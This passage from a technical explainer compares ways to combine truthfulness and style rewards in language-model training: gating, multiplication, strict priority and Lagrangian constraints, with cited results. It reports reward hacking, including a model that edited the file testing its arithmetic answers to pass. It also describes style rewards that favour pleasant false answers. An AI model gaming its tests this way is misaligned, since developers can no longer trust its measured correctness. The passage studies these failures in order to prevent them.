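If every sampled answer to a question is wrong, every gated reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from them. This is common on hard questions. A model that is right 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of producing at least one correct answer in a group of 16. The chance of at least two, the minimum needed to compare the style of correct answers, is about 1%. A style reward without the gate would still train the model on these questions, but it would mostly teach it to make wrong answers more pleasant.

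One way around this is to teach the model to solve the problems before rewarding it for style. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a project at the Chinese company Baidu, does this for maths. If the model solves a problem in fewer than half of eight attempts, the trainer gives it a chain of sub-questions leading up to the problem. The model earns partial credit for each correct sub-answer if all the earlier ones are also correct.

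The second stage uses the original problems and introduces the correctness requirement. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one earns a score for the quality of its reasoning. A judge model labels each step as useful, mechanical, redundant, a reversal or an error. The score rises with the share of useful steps, and falls with the shares of the other kinds and with the total number of steps.

With an 8-billion-parameter model, ordinary training on correctness gave an average accuracy of 55.8% across four tests. The first stage of SCOPE-RL reached 65.9%, and the second reached 66.4% while shortening the average answer from 6,948 tokens to 5,815. Mixing the two stages gave only 61.0%. On one half of the AIME 2025 competition, the gated stage reduced the share of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts from 93.3% to 80.0%, though the set is so small that this is a difference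 of two problems.

The second stage's results also depend heavily on which reward terms apply to correct answers. When Liu, Xu and colleagues removed the term for useful steps but kept the penalties, answers shrank to 4,281 tokens and accuracy fell to 58.8%, about seven points below where the stage had started, even though wrong answers still earned no reward.

Maths training usually has no equivalent of "I don't know". If the truth score counts abstentions as truthful, as in the antibiotics example, they pass the gate, and the model has something to learn from on questions it can't answer. It could learn to abstain, and to do so warmly. Whether that is good depends on how often it abstains on questions it could have answered.

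### Where to put the threshold

A correct maths answer is easy to define, but a long factual answer can be mostly true. Suppose an answer makes 20 claims, its truth score is the share that are correct, and it needs a truth score of at least 0.9 to get credit for style. With a style weight of 1 and a style score of 0.8, an answer with 18 correct claims gets a reward of 1.7 (0.9 + 0.8), while one with 17 gets only its truth score of 0.85. A checker's mistake about one claim can therefore halve the reward.

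For answers that meet the threshold, the gated reward is a weighted sum again. The vague half-truth about antibiotics (truth 0.5, style 0.7) passes a threshold of 0.5, and a high enough style weight then puts it ahead of the warm true answer, as before. A threshold of 0.6 prevents this at any style weight. The gate therefore protects against falsehood only in answers below the threshold, which someone has to choose.

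Setting the threshold at 1 closes this loophole but treats small errors like large ones. An answer with one wrong claim out of 20 gets no credit for style, just like an answer with 20 wrong claims. The formula at the start of the section still gives the two answers different truth scores. Liu and colleagues did the same in a programming task, where a program earned a reward equal to the share of tests it passed but got its length reward only if it passed them all. A stricter gate that cancels the whole reward, or a checker that scores the whole answer as either 1 or 0, gives an answer with one wrong claim the same reward as an answer with 20.

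Developers faced this choice well before the recent work on reasoning models. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on a family of language models, describes a reward based on either a safety score or a helpfulness score. Meta used the safety score if it had tagged the prompt as likely to draw an unsafe answer, or if the answer's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise it used the helpfulness score. Meta then rescaled the chosen score to stabilize training and balance the score against the KL penalty.

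On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the answers that scored below 0.15 were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of all unsafe answers. On an untagged prompt, an unsafe answer that the threshold missed could earn the full reward for being helpful. A higher threshold would presumably have caught more unsafe answers, but also more answers that were safe.

Switching between scores also gives a weaker guarantee than adding a style score to the truth score. Under Meta's rule, an unsafe answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets 0.14, while a safe but useless answer to an ordinary question might get 0.05 for helpfulness, so the unsafe answer scores higher. This can't happen when an answer that passes the gate keeps its truth score and adds a non-negative style score.

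### Multiplying the scores

Multiplying the truth score by the style score is an alternative to setting a threshold. Li, Lou and colleagues show that the two methods are equivalent when truth scores are either 0 or 1. When scores can fall in between, multiplication makes the effect of style grow gradually with the truth score, instead of starting abruptly at a threshold. *What Broke & Why* also has a chapter on a smooth correctness gate, which Verma recommends when a model has learned to exploit a reward with several parts.

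Li, Lou and colleagues compared multiplication with thresholds in chat training, where a reward model gave each answer a continuous quality score. When they multiplied that score by a factor that shrinks with length, an 8-billion-parameter model improved from 77.2 to 92.8 on one set of chat prompts, while its answers stayed at about 1,180 tokens. Training without length control reached 90.6 but doubled the length. Every threshold they tried led to lower quality than training without length control, and to answers shorter than the original model's. They attribute this to the sudden jump in reward at the threshold. The quality score measured what people prefer, so the result may not carry over exactly to a score for truth.

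There is also some evidence that multiplying scores works better than adding them. In *ToolRLA* (2026), which trains models to use software tools, replacing the product of scores with a sum raised the rate of tool errors from 15% to 22%, because the model could make up for choosing the wrong tool by filling in its settings well. In *Trust Your Memory* (2026), a study of smart-home assistants, a similar change lowered overall accuracy by 4.62%. But the product in *ToolRLA* combined different parts of correctness, so that result offers little evidence about trading truth for style.

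The experiments by Damani and colleagues are closer to that question. They multiply a correctness score by a second model's estimate of the probability that the answer came from a set of example answers and not from the model in training. Adding the two scores worked about as well as multiplying them when the task was to fix bugs in programs, but the difference was large on arithmetic puzzles where the model could cheat by editing the file that tested its answer. Cheating answers passed the test, but the second model learned to recognize them, so the product fell towards zero, while the sum still included the point for passing. The model cheated on about 1% of answers when the reward was the product, compared with above 96% when the reward was correctness alone, even with a KL penalty.

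When a reward multiplies truth by style, a low style score can cancel a high truth score, which helps when the truth score is wrong and hurts when it is right. In the antibiotics example, "I don't know" would get 0, the same as the false answer. The formula truth · (1 + b · style) avoids this by adding 1 to the style part, but partly true answers can still gain from style. The half-truth then gets 0.5 · (1 + 0.7b), which is more than the abstention's 1 whenever the style weight b is above about 1.43. If style counted only when the truth score reached a threshold of 1, the half-truth would get 0.5 at any style weight, and the abstention would always score higher.

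## Putting truth strictly first

Under a gated reward, good style can't make up for a false answer, but the reward can still favour a less accurate way of working, such as reasoning briefly when longer reasoning is right more often. Strict priority prevents this because style only decides between options that are equally accurate. Strict priority is also called lexicographic order, because dictionaries sort words by the first letter and then, among words that share it, by the second.

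### Ranking answers and ranking policies

Strict priority can apply to single answers or to whole policies. When it applies to answers, the answer with the higher truth score ranks first, and style scores only break ties. In the antibiotics example, the warm true answer ranks first, followed by the plain true answer, "I don't know", and the warm false answer. The gated reward gives this order at any positive style weight.

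The rule compares policies by their average truth scores, then by their average style scores if the truth averages are equal. In the previous section's example, long reasoning now beats brief reasoning by 60% to 50%, however concise the brief reasoning is. The ranking of answers can't settle this choice, because it doesn't determine how much extra risk of a wrong answer is worth accepting for a better style.

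For policies, strict priority sets that exchange rate at zero. The standard theory of choice under risk assumes continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. With truth and style weights of 1, the plain true answer earns 1.4, the same as a gamble with a 2/3 chance of the warm true answer and a 1/3 chance of the false one. Under the gated reward, the matching risk of a false answer is 1/8. Under strict priority no such gamble exists, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of the false answer is worse than the plain truth. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman state this as an axiom about critically unsafe outcomes in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025). They build on Hausner's 1954 theorem that preferences that break continuity but satisfy the other standard axioms correspond to a list of utilities, compared in order.

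This can lead to choices few developers would want. Suppose one policy gives the false answer 1% of the time and the warm, true answer otherwise, while another gives the false answer 0.9% of the time and says "I don't know" otherwise. Strict priority ranks the second policy higher.

The KL penalty causes a further problem if it is part of the first objective. Exactly one policy maximizes average truth minus the penalty, so there are no ties for style to break, and style has no influence. In the example at β = 0.5, the false-answer rate stays at 4.3%. A developer can instead attach the penalty to the style objective. The first stage then rules out the false answer, and the second gives the warm true answer a probability of 50.7%, the plain true one 34.0% and the abstention 15.3%. Under the weighted sum and the gated reward, even the ideal policy sometimes gives the false answer. But a neural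 network normally gives every possible answer some probability, so training can approach the two-stage ideal without reaching it.

### Ties are rare when scores are precise

If truth scores are always 0 or 1, many answers tie, and style scores break the ties. If the truth score is instead the share of claims that are correct, a plain answer with one error in 50 claims gets 0.98 and a warm answer with three errors in 100 gets 0.97. Under strict priority, the plain answer is chosen no matter how much weight the developer puts on style or how unpleasant the answer is to read. Scores this precise rarely tie, so style rarely affects which answer is chosen.

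Checker errors make this worse. If the checker misjudges two of the 100 claims in the warm answer, that answer's score can rise to 0.99 and reverse the ranking. Such small errors then decide choices that the developer meant to leave to style. Average scores for whole policies vary continuously, so they almost never tie.

### What a tolerance gives up

The usual repair is a tolerance, which treats small differences in truth as ties. With a tolerance of 0.02, the answers at 0.98 and 0.97 count as equal, and the warm one wins. The obvious cost is a little truth. A less obvious one is that comparing answers in pairs can go round in a circle:

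| Answer | Truth score | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.98 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.965 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.95 | 0.8 |

B beats A on style because their truth scores are within 0.02 of each other, and C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C on truth because their truth scores are 0.03 apart.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) avoids the circle by measuring from the most truthful option available. In this example, A and B remain, and B wins. But if A is missing, B becomes the most truthful option, C is within 0.02 of it, and C wins. When a trainer samples a small group of answers, the winner can therefore depend on which other answers are in the group.

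Tercan and Prabhu (2024) use a fixed threshold in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*. Truth scores above the threshold count as equal to it, so with a threshold of 0.95, all three answers tie on truth and C wins. This rule never produces circular preferences, and the comparison between two answers doesn't depend on which other answers are available. But it ignores any improvement in truth above 0.95, whereas a gated reward would still increase with it. Below 0.95 the original problem returns, so an answer at 0.94 beats one at 0.93 regardless of style.

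Tolerances can also add up when a model makes a series of choices. Skalse and colleagues show that a tolerance of τ on every action can reduce the first objective by up to τ/(1 − γ) in the long run, where γ is the discount factor, a number below 1 that shrinks a reward for each step of delay. At γ = 0.99, the possible loss is 100 times the tolerance. Choosing between finished answers is a single step, so the loss is at most τ. But a model writes an answer one token at a time, and a tolerance on every token could lead to a large loss.

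### Copying the order with a large weight

A weighted sum can reproduce strict priority over answers if the truth weight is large enough. Call the truth weight a and the style weight b. Let g be the smallest gap between two different truth scores, and let R be the range of style scores, from lowest to highest. If answer 1 is more truthful than answer 2, its lead in reward is

a · (truth 1 − truth 2) + b · (style 1 − style 2) ≥ a · g − b · R.

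The more truthful response is certain to get the higher total score if a is greater than b · R/g, where a is the truth weight, b is the style weight, R is the range of style scores, and g is the smallest gap between unequal truth scores. For example, if truth scores come in steps of 0.01 and style scores range from 0 to 1, the truth weight must be more than 100 times the style weight. If two responses have equal truth scores, style decides between them, as it should.

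The required ratio can be much larger for long answers. Suppose an answer's truth score is the share of its claims that are correct, and answers contain up to 100 claims. The scores 98/99 and 99/100 differ by 1/9,900, so the ratio must exceed 9,900.

Even a very large truth weight can rank policies differently from a rule that puts truth strictly first, although it ranks individual answers in the same order. Suppose truth has a weight of 100 and style a weight of 1. A policy that always answers "I don't know" averages 100. A policy that gives the false answer 0.5% of the time and the warm, true answer otherwise averages 100.1, so it scores higher despite being less truthful. A larger truth weight would reverse this comparison, but the same problem would occur at a lower rate of false answers.

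Large weights also weaken the training signal for style. Suppose a group contains each of the four antibiotics answers once. With weights of 1 and 1, normalization leaves the warm true answer 0.67 ahead of the plain true one. With weights of 100 and 1, that lead shrinks to 0.004. The model will learn almost nothing about warmth until it produces groups in which every answer is true.

A reward can be called lexicographic without guaranteeing that the primary criteria come first. *EvoIdeator* (2026), a method for training models to propose scientific ideas, uses what it calls a lexicographic reward, with five primary criteria and four secondary ones, each worth a point. If an idea meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of criteria it meets, primary and secondary. An idea that meets all five primary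 criteria earns 5, while one that meets three primary and all four secondary criteria earns 7. The aim was to give the model more feedback early in training, but under this formula an idea can get a higher reward by failing a primary criterion.

### Debreu's theorem

If truth scores are continuous, the gap between two scores can be arbitrarily small, so no weight is large enough to always put truth first. In 1954, the economist Gérard Debreu proved the stronger result that no formula giving each option a single real number, whether a weighted sum or anything else, can represent an order that ranks options by one continuous quantity and uses another only to break ties.

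To see why, suppose such a formula existed. At any given truth level, an answer with a style score of 1 would get a higher number than one with a style score of 0, so each truth level would take up an interval on the number line. Every answer at a higher truth level would score above that whole interval, so the intervals for different truth levels couldn't overlap. Each interval would contain at least one fraction, and no two intervals could contain the same one. But there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so there aren't enough fractions for all the truth levels.

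Computers store scores with limited precision, so a large enough weight on truth could, in principle, always put truth first when ranking individual answers. But a policy's average truthfulness varies continuously with the probabilities it assigns to answers, so no fixed reward can rank all policies strictly by truth first. This is a good reason to build algorithms that keep truth separate from the other objectives.

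### Algorithms for strict priority

Skalse and colleagues developed two kinds of algorithm. The first estimates the value of each action in each situation, separately for every objective. To choose an action, it finds the best value for the first objective and discards every action that falls short by more than the tolerance. It repeats this for each later objective among the remaining actions, then picks at random from those left. Sometimes it tries a random action instead, so that it keeps learning about all of them. It updates the estimates after each action. When it predicts future rewards for a lower objective, it considers only actions that the higher objectives would allow.

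In the antibiotics example, with a tolerance of 0.1, the truth step removes the false answer and the style step leaves only the warm true one. Skalse and colleagues prove that this kind of algorithm reaches the strict optimum under conditions that include finite numbers of situations and actions, bounded rewards, and trying every action in every situation infinitely often. The tolerance must also be smaller than the smallest gap between action values, and that gap is usually impossible to know in advance.

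Their second kind of algorithm adjusts the policy directly, as language model training usually does. It first maximizes the first objective and records the level reached. It then maximizes the second objective while keeping the first within a small tolerance of that level. A Lagrange multiplier enforces each constraint. The algorithm runs these stages together rather than one after another, using slower learning rates for the less important objectives. In practice, each update is a weighted sum, and the algorithm keeps changing the weights.

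Unlike with an ordinary constraint, the developer doesn't need to know what level of truth is achievable, because the algorithm finds it. But the guarantees apply only to the end of training, and a policy may put other goals ahead of truth before then. With a neural network, they often cover only a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

Skalse and colleagues tested their methods on small control tasks in which safety came first and performance second. In a grid with unsafe squares, one of their algorithms was the safest of all those tested but never earned any reward, much like a language model that always answers "I don't know". In a driving task, no algorithm made the car much safer than random driving, but the strict-priority ones still improved their performance, which Skalse and colleagues describe as failing gracefully. This would be less reassuring in a language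 model, because a model that couldn't become more truthful would still become more appealing to users.

Tercan and Prabhu show that value-based algorithms can fail badly when they use thresholds. In their maze, the first objective is to reach a goal, and the second is to avoid bad tiles. The reward for the goal comes only on arrival, and the discount factor makes it worth less from further away. If the threshold equals the full reward, only the final move can meet it. On every earlier move, the algorithm considers only the first objective and takes the shortest path, straight through the bad tiles. Without discounting, every move meets the threshold, so nothing makes the algorithm reach the goal. Adding a tolerance solves the problem only if the discount factor is below about 0.62, and researchers usually set it close to 1. Language model training has a similar reward pattern when the truth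 score comes only at the end of an answer.

Their alternative works with gradients. An objective's gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters improves it fastest. Each update has four steps:

1. Find the most important objective that is still below its threshold. If there is none, take the last objective, which has no threshold.
2. Compute its gradient.
3. Compare this direction with the gradient of each more important objective in turn. If the angle between them is too wide, turn the direction until it is within the limit.
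4. Check the result against all the more important objectives again, because a later turn can undo an earlier one. Take a small step if it passes, and stop if it doesn't.

The angle is limited to 90 degrees minus a safety margin, because a step at exactly 90 degrees can lower the more important objective unless the step is infinitely small. Tercan and Prabhu prove that small enough steps avoid lowering it when the objectives are smooth and have a single peak, which isn't true of neural networks in general. In practice, the method solved one maze in only 7 of 10 runs and another in 4 of 10. In a third task, it could find the right one of 32 fruits by comparing six nutrients in order, but only with a suitable safety margin.

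### Self-Priority Alignment

*SPA* (Huang, Wang and Zhang, 2025), a paper for the AAAI 2026 conference, applies strict priority to a language model's training data. In its method, Self-Priority Alignment, the model writes several answers to a prompt and scores each from 1 to 10 for helpfulness and for either honesty or harmlessness. The model then writes an improved answer from all of these answers and their scores. The researchers remove unreliable examples and form pairs in which the preferred answer has the higher honesty score, or the higher helpfulness score if honesty is equal. They then train the model to make the preferred answers more likely.

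They tested honesty on HoneSet, a collection of prompts that call for a model to admit its limits, such as having no access to live information. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average honesty score rose from 6.30 to 7.75 out of 10, and helpfulness rose slightly, from 7.75 to 7.83. GPT-4o assigned these scores. In a separate check on pairs of answers, it agreed with human judges 86% of the time on honesty and 76% on helpfulness. The result is encouraging, but admitting limits is only one part of truthfulness.

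The training formula reintroduces a trade-off between honesty and helpfulness. It gives each pair of answers a weight that grows with the difference between their total scores, which are the sum of honesty and helpfulness. Suppose one answer scores 9 for honesty and 5 for helpfulness, while another scores 6 and 8. The first is clearly more honest, but both totals are 14, so the pair has a weight of zero and the model learns nothing from it. If two answers are equally honest and one is three points more helpful, the pair does count. The formula never trains the model to prefer the less honest answer, but it can ignore pairs in which honesty and helpfulness conflict.

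Such cases may be fairly rare in the data. Huang and colleagues keep a prompt only if the improved answer beats every earlier one on both scores, so the two scores never conflict in a pair that includes the improved answer. The weighting also made little difference on HoneSet, where a version without it scored 7.74 for honesty and 7.72 for helpfulness.

A comparison with fixed weights, on prompts about harmful requests, casts more doubt on whether strict priority explains the gains. When Huang and colleagues built pairs from a sum that gave harmlessness nine times the weight of helpfulness, the model scored 9.90 for harmlessness and 6.17 for helpfulness. Self-Priority Alignment also scored 9.90 for harmlessness but 7.14 for helpfulness. With whole-number scores from 1 to 10, though, the weighted sum also ranks answers by harmlessness first, except that an answer one point less harmless but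 nine points more helpful ties. The two methods therefore rank answers almost identically, and the extra helpfulness probably comes from the improved answers, the filtering or chance.

### Cohere's LMOPD

The most direct test of strict priority in a large language model comes from the AI company Cohere. Jang, Campos and Qi introduced a method called LMOPD in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026). They train specialist models, each for a different quality such as correct reasoning or brevity. A student model then writes answers to maths problems and learns to match a specialist's probabilities for each next token in those answers.

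A routing rule determines which specialist corrects each answer. In the simpler of two experiments, the order is correctness, then reasoning quality, then conciseness. Wrong answers and correct answers whose reasoning is worse than their group's average go to a specialist in correctness and reasoning. A correct answer with good enough reasoning goes to the conciseness specialist if it is longer than its group's norm, and otherwise gets no specialist correction. The rule also works when every answer to a problem is wrong, whereas gated rewards provide no training signal in that case.

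Routing alone doesn't stop the conciseness specialist from teaching habits that harm correctness, so LMOPD adds a projection similar to Tercan and Prabhu's, but applies it to probabilities instead of gradients. For every possible next token, it takes the logarithm of the ratio of the specialist's probability to the student's, then subtracts the average. If this list of corrections points against a more important specialist's list, LMOPD removes the opposing part.

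The antibiotics example can show the effect if we treat each answer as a single token. The student gives each answer a probability of 25%. One specialist is the ideal policy for truth alone and the other is the ideal policy for style alone, both at β = 0.5.

| Correction | Plain true | Warm true | Warm false | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Style specialist | −0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | −1 |
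| Style specialist after projection | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0 | −0.67 |

Multiplying the first two rows entry by entry and adding the results gives −2, and the negative sign means that the specialists disagree. The projection adds two-thirds of the truth row to the style row, which is just enough to bring this sum to zero. Without it, the style specialist would raise the false answer's probability to 53.0%. With it, the false answer falls to 22.9% and the warm true one rises to 39.1%. (LMOPD also scales the corrections by 0.9, which these figures leave out.)

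Jang and colleagues tested a model with about 30 billion parameters on three maths competitions, with 50 answers to each problem. They compared LMOPD with GDPO, with a gated reward, and with Rewarded Soup, which averages the specialists' parameters. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the correctness weight comes first in each ratio.

| Model | Accuracy | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
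| Original model | 0.711 | 0.719 | 0.785 |
| GDPO, 1:1:1 | 0.559 | 0.640 | 0.886 |
| GDPO, 5:1:1 | 0.607 | 0.673 | 0.862 |
| GDPO, 25:1:1 | 0.700 | 0.717 | 0.810 |
| Gated reward | 0.734 | 0.739 | 0.799 |
| Rewarded Soup, equal | 0.731 | 0.750 | 0.804 |
| Rewarded Soup, 2:1 | 0.735 | 0.762 | 0.797 |
| LMOPD | 0.745 | 0.772 | 0.798 |
| Correctness and reasoning specialist | 0.744 | 0.770 | 0.796 |
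| Conciseness specialist | 0.711 | 0.708 | 0.813 |

With equal weights, GDPO shortened the average answer from 16,300 tokens to 6,200 and lowered accuracy by 15 points. Weighting correctness 25:1 recovered most of the loss but still left the model slightly less accurate than before training. GDPO normalizes each score separately before adding them, so when all the answers to a problem are correct, or all are wrong, correctness has no effect on the update and the other scores determine it, whatever the weights. This may explain why accuracy still fell at 25:1, a ratio more than large enough to rank every correct answer above every wrong one if the scores were simply added.

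LMOPD kept all of the specialist's accuracy, but its lead over the simpler gated reward was only 1.1 points. Three LMOPD runs ended between 0.741 and 0.751, all above the gated reward's 0.734, though Jang and colleagues trained the gated model only once. LMOPD barely improved conciseness, scoring 0.798 against 0.796 for the correctness and reasoning specialist. It also requires extra training, because each specialist needs 300 steps of its own before the student's 40 steps begin.

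The second experiment used four specialists and five objectives, ordered as in the columns below. Each figure is the share of the best specialist's gain that a method kept, so 0% matches the original model and 100% matches the best specialist.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct reasoning | Checking | Efficiency | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO, equal weights | −373.4% | −265.0% | −161.5% | 95.1% | 182.1% |
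| GDPO, 25:1:1 | −25.7% | 5.6% | −35.6% | 36.0% | 46.3% |
| Gated reward | 57.1% | 55.7% | 3.2% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Rewarded Soup, equal | 31.4% | 51.6% | −2.3% | 28.7% | 40.2% |
| Rewarded Soup, 2:1:1:1 | 30.5% | 63.5% | 4.2% | 19.2% | 28.5% |
| LMOPD, random routing, no projection | −53.7% | −2.0% | −39.6% | 53.8% | 75.6% |
| LMOPD, no projection | 54.0% | 69.5% | −18.4% | 4.3% | 39.7% |
| LMOPD | 90.6% | 88.6% | −6.8% | −2.4% | 28.0% |

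LMOPD did best on the two most important objectives. The projection seems to matter in this experiment, whereas in the first it could affect only 0.6% of answers. However, the percentages make the differences look large. The best specialist was only about 4 points more accurate than the original model, so LMOPD's lead over the gated reward is 1.4 points. The margin of error is also wide, and Jang and colleagues ran this experiment only once.

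The lower objectives did worse as a result. Checking and efficiency ended slightly below the original model, while the gated reward improved both. Jang and colleagues warn that strict routing can leave later specialists with too few answers, because an answer reaches them only after passing every earlier test. If 70% of answers are correct and half of the remaining answers pass each later test, only about 4% reach the fifth objective's specialist. They suggest guaranteeing each specialist a minimum share of answers or softening the priorities, either of which would make the order less strict.

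Jang and colleagues call LMOPD a local heuristic and don't claim that it finds the best policy under strict priority. They tested it only on maths, with a proprietary model and training set. Correctness in maths is also an unusually convenient first objective, because most answers were right, so they tied on correctness and moved on to the next test. Under the same rule, a long factual answer with a single wrong claim would go to the truth specialist, and style would rarely be considered unless the developer added a threshold or tolerance.

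## Requiring a level of truthfulness with a Lagrange multiplier

Strict priority raises truth as far as it will go before style counts for anything. A constraint asks for less. The developer states how truthful the model must be on average, and training maximizes style among the policies that are at least that truthful. With a required average truth score m and a style weight b, the problem is:

maximize b · average style score − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

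subject to average truth score ≥ m

If there are several style scores, their weighted sum goes in the first line. In their paper on optimistic primal-dual training, Li and colleagues state the general problem in this form, with weights on some qualities and a minimum level for each of the others.

In the antibiotics example, truth scores are 0 or 1, so an average of 0.95 means that 5% of answers are false. The calculations below use 5% as the limit.

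### From a requirement to a penalty

The usual training algorithms maximize a reward and have no direct way to enforce a side condition. Lagrange's method moves the condition into the objective, using a multiplier λ that is never negative:

L(π, λ) = b · average style − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + λ · (average truth − m)

This works as if an opponent saw the policy and then picked λ to minimize L. If the policy falls short of m, the last bracket is negative, and the opponent can lower L without limit by raising λ. If the policy exceeds m, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which leaves the original objective. A trainer who expects this opponent has to meet the requirement first and can then maximize style.

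In practice, the algorithm works in the other order. It takes the current λ as given, improves the policy, and then adjusts λ. For a given λ, the term −λ · m is a constant, so the policy is simply training on the reward λ · truth + b · style. The multiplier is therefore a truth weight, but one that the algorithm sets. Each round has three steps:

1. Sample answers and update the policy on the reward λ · truth + b · style, with the usual KL penalty.
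2. Measure the average truth score of the policy's answers and subtract it from m. The result is the violation, which is negative if there is slack.
3. Add η times the violation to λ, where η is a step size. If λ would fall below zero, set it to zero.

Researchers call this a primal-dual method because it alternates between choosing a policy (the primal, or original, problem) and choosing λ (the dual problem).

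Suppose the style weight is 3, λ starts at 1 and η is 5. Suppose also that step 1 always reaches the ideal policy for the current λ, which real training doesn't do.

| Round | λ | False-answer rate | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 52.9% | +2.40 |
| 2 | 3.40 | 0.9% | −0.20 |
| 3 | 3.19 | 1.4% | −0.18 |
| 4 | 3.01 | 2.0% | −0.15 |
| 5 | 2.86 | 2.7% | −0.12 |

In round 1, the rate is 47.9 percentage points over the limit, so λ rises by 5 × 0.479. That is too much, so λ then falls while the rate rises towards the limit. By round 10, λ is 2.55 and the rate is 4.8%. They settle at 2.53 and 5%.

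*Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes a version of this loop in which the objective is to shorten answers and the requirement is that the model's accuracy stay within a tolerance of the reference model's. At each step, the trainer measures both models on the same batch of questions. With a batch of 64 questions and an accuracy of 80%, chance alone moves the measured accuracy by about 5 points, so the trainer would need to average over many batches to enforce a tolerance of 1 point.

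The choice of constraint matters. *LACONIC* (2026) does the reverse, limiting average length and maximizing task reward within that limit. If a task needs more words than the limit allows, the model has to sacrifice correctness.

### The same policy as a weighted sum

The policy always trains on λ · truth + b · style, so a constrained run that settles at λ = 2.53 has found the best policy for a weighted sum with a truth weight of 2.53. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in general, if some policy meets the requirements with room to spare, the best constrained policy is also the best policy for a weighted sum with the right multipliers as weights.

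For each style weight, the table gives the truth weight that holds the false-answer rate at 5%, and the resulting policy. The last column repeats the false-answer rate when the truth weight stays at 1.

| Style weight | Truth weight needed | Plain true | Warm true | Abstention | Warm false | Warm false, truth weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.92 | 31.7% | 31.7% | 31.7% | 5.0% | 4.3% |
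| 1 | 1.53 | 32.3% | 48.2% | 14.5% | 5.0% | 13.3% |
| 2 | 2.06 | 27.7% | 61.7% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 30.3% |
| 3 | 2.53 | 21.5% | 71.5% | 2.0% | 5.0% | 52.9% |

Some choice of weights can produce any ideal policy that a constraint can. But a constraint keeps the false-answer rate at its limit when another weight changes. Suppose a developer finds by trial and error that a truth weight of 1.53 gives a 5% false-answer rate when the style weight is 1. If a colleague later raises the style weight to 3 and retrains, the rate rises to 27.9%. If the developer had instead set a 5% limit, retraining would raise the multiplier λ to 2.53 and the rate would stay at 5%.

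The constraint can also lead to more false answers than the weighted sum. If the colleague instead starts from weights of 2.53 and 3 and lowers the style weight to 1, the weighted sum brings false answers down to 0.7%, while the constraint lets them rise back to 5%. Training under the constraint uses the full 5% whenever false answers have better style. Anyone who wants fewer false answers than the limit allows also needs to keep some fixed weight on truth.

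The final λ is the rate at which the best achievable value of the objective rises as the developer relaxes the limit. At a style weight of 3, relaxing the limit from 5% to 6% would raise that value by about 0.01 × 2.53, or 0.025. A very large λ is a sign that the requirement greatly lowers the achievable objective, and possibly that it is impossible to meet.

Even with a constraint, the reward can rank false answers above true ones. If the reference model rarely gives the false answer, as in the first section's example, the policy can meet the limit with λ at zero, and the reward then ranks the warm, false answer first.

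### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) knew of no work before their *Safe RLHF* that combined constrained reinforcement learning with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train language models. Their method constrains harm, not falsehood.

The researchers began by separating judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness, which earlier projects had often combined. Crowdworkers first labelled each answer as safe or unsafe, checking it against 14 categories of harm. They then compared answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question like how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer can be rated both more helpful and more harmful than the alternative. The workers agreed with each other on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, compared with 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference.

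The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model of the usual kind. The harm comparisons train a cost model, but comparisons reveal only differences between answers, and a limit needs a fixed point on the scale. Dai and colleagues therefore added the safe and unsafe labels to the cost model's training, so that harmful answers should score above zero and harmless ones below it. The requirement is then that the average cost stays at or below a threshold. (They first wrote the limit for every answer and replaced it with an average because the original was too hard to enforce.)

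The training loop uses Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, an algorithm that limits how far one update can move the model. It updates λ on a logarithmic scale:

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (average cost − threshold)

This keeps λ positive, and α is its step size. A moving average of recent costs smooths out noise from single batches. The algorithm also divides the combined policy update by 1 + λ so that updates don't grow with λ.

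Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small model that gave harmful answers to 53.08% of their test prompts. They ran the procedure three times, collecting new labels each time. In the second and third rounds, they also added prompts that researchers had used to draw out harmful answers, and they tightened the threshold from 0 to −3. The final model gave harmful answers to 2.45% of the test prompts. Human judges also found it much more helpful than Alpaca-7B, by 364 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players.

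This is a large improvement, but the new data and the tighter threshold presumably account for much of it. The comparison with fixed weights is better evidence of the multiplier's own effect. Dai and colleagues trained models on helpfulness minus a fixed multiple of the cost, using seven multiples between 0.01 and 100. The lowest two and highest three improved one quality but worsened the other. Multiples of 1 and 2 did better, but the moving multiplier still beat both when GPT-4 judged the answers.

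Every constrained optimum is also the optimum of some weighted sum, so this result needs an explanation. The best weight may have been between the ones they tried, for example between 2 and 5. Or changing the weight during training may itself help, by penalizing harm heavily while the model is still harmful and less heavily later. Both explanations fit the experiment. The results do suggest that adjusting the multiplier during training can find a good weight in one run, where a developer testing fixed weights might need many.

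Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object to the cost model. Five answers to a prompt yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels and push the cost of a safe answer above zero just because the other answers were safer. A limit based on a misplaced zero point is also wrong. In one of their examples, a novelist asks how a character might pick a lock, and the cost model rates a reply that suggests calling a locksmith as unsafe.

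### Putting truth in the place of harm

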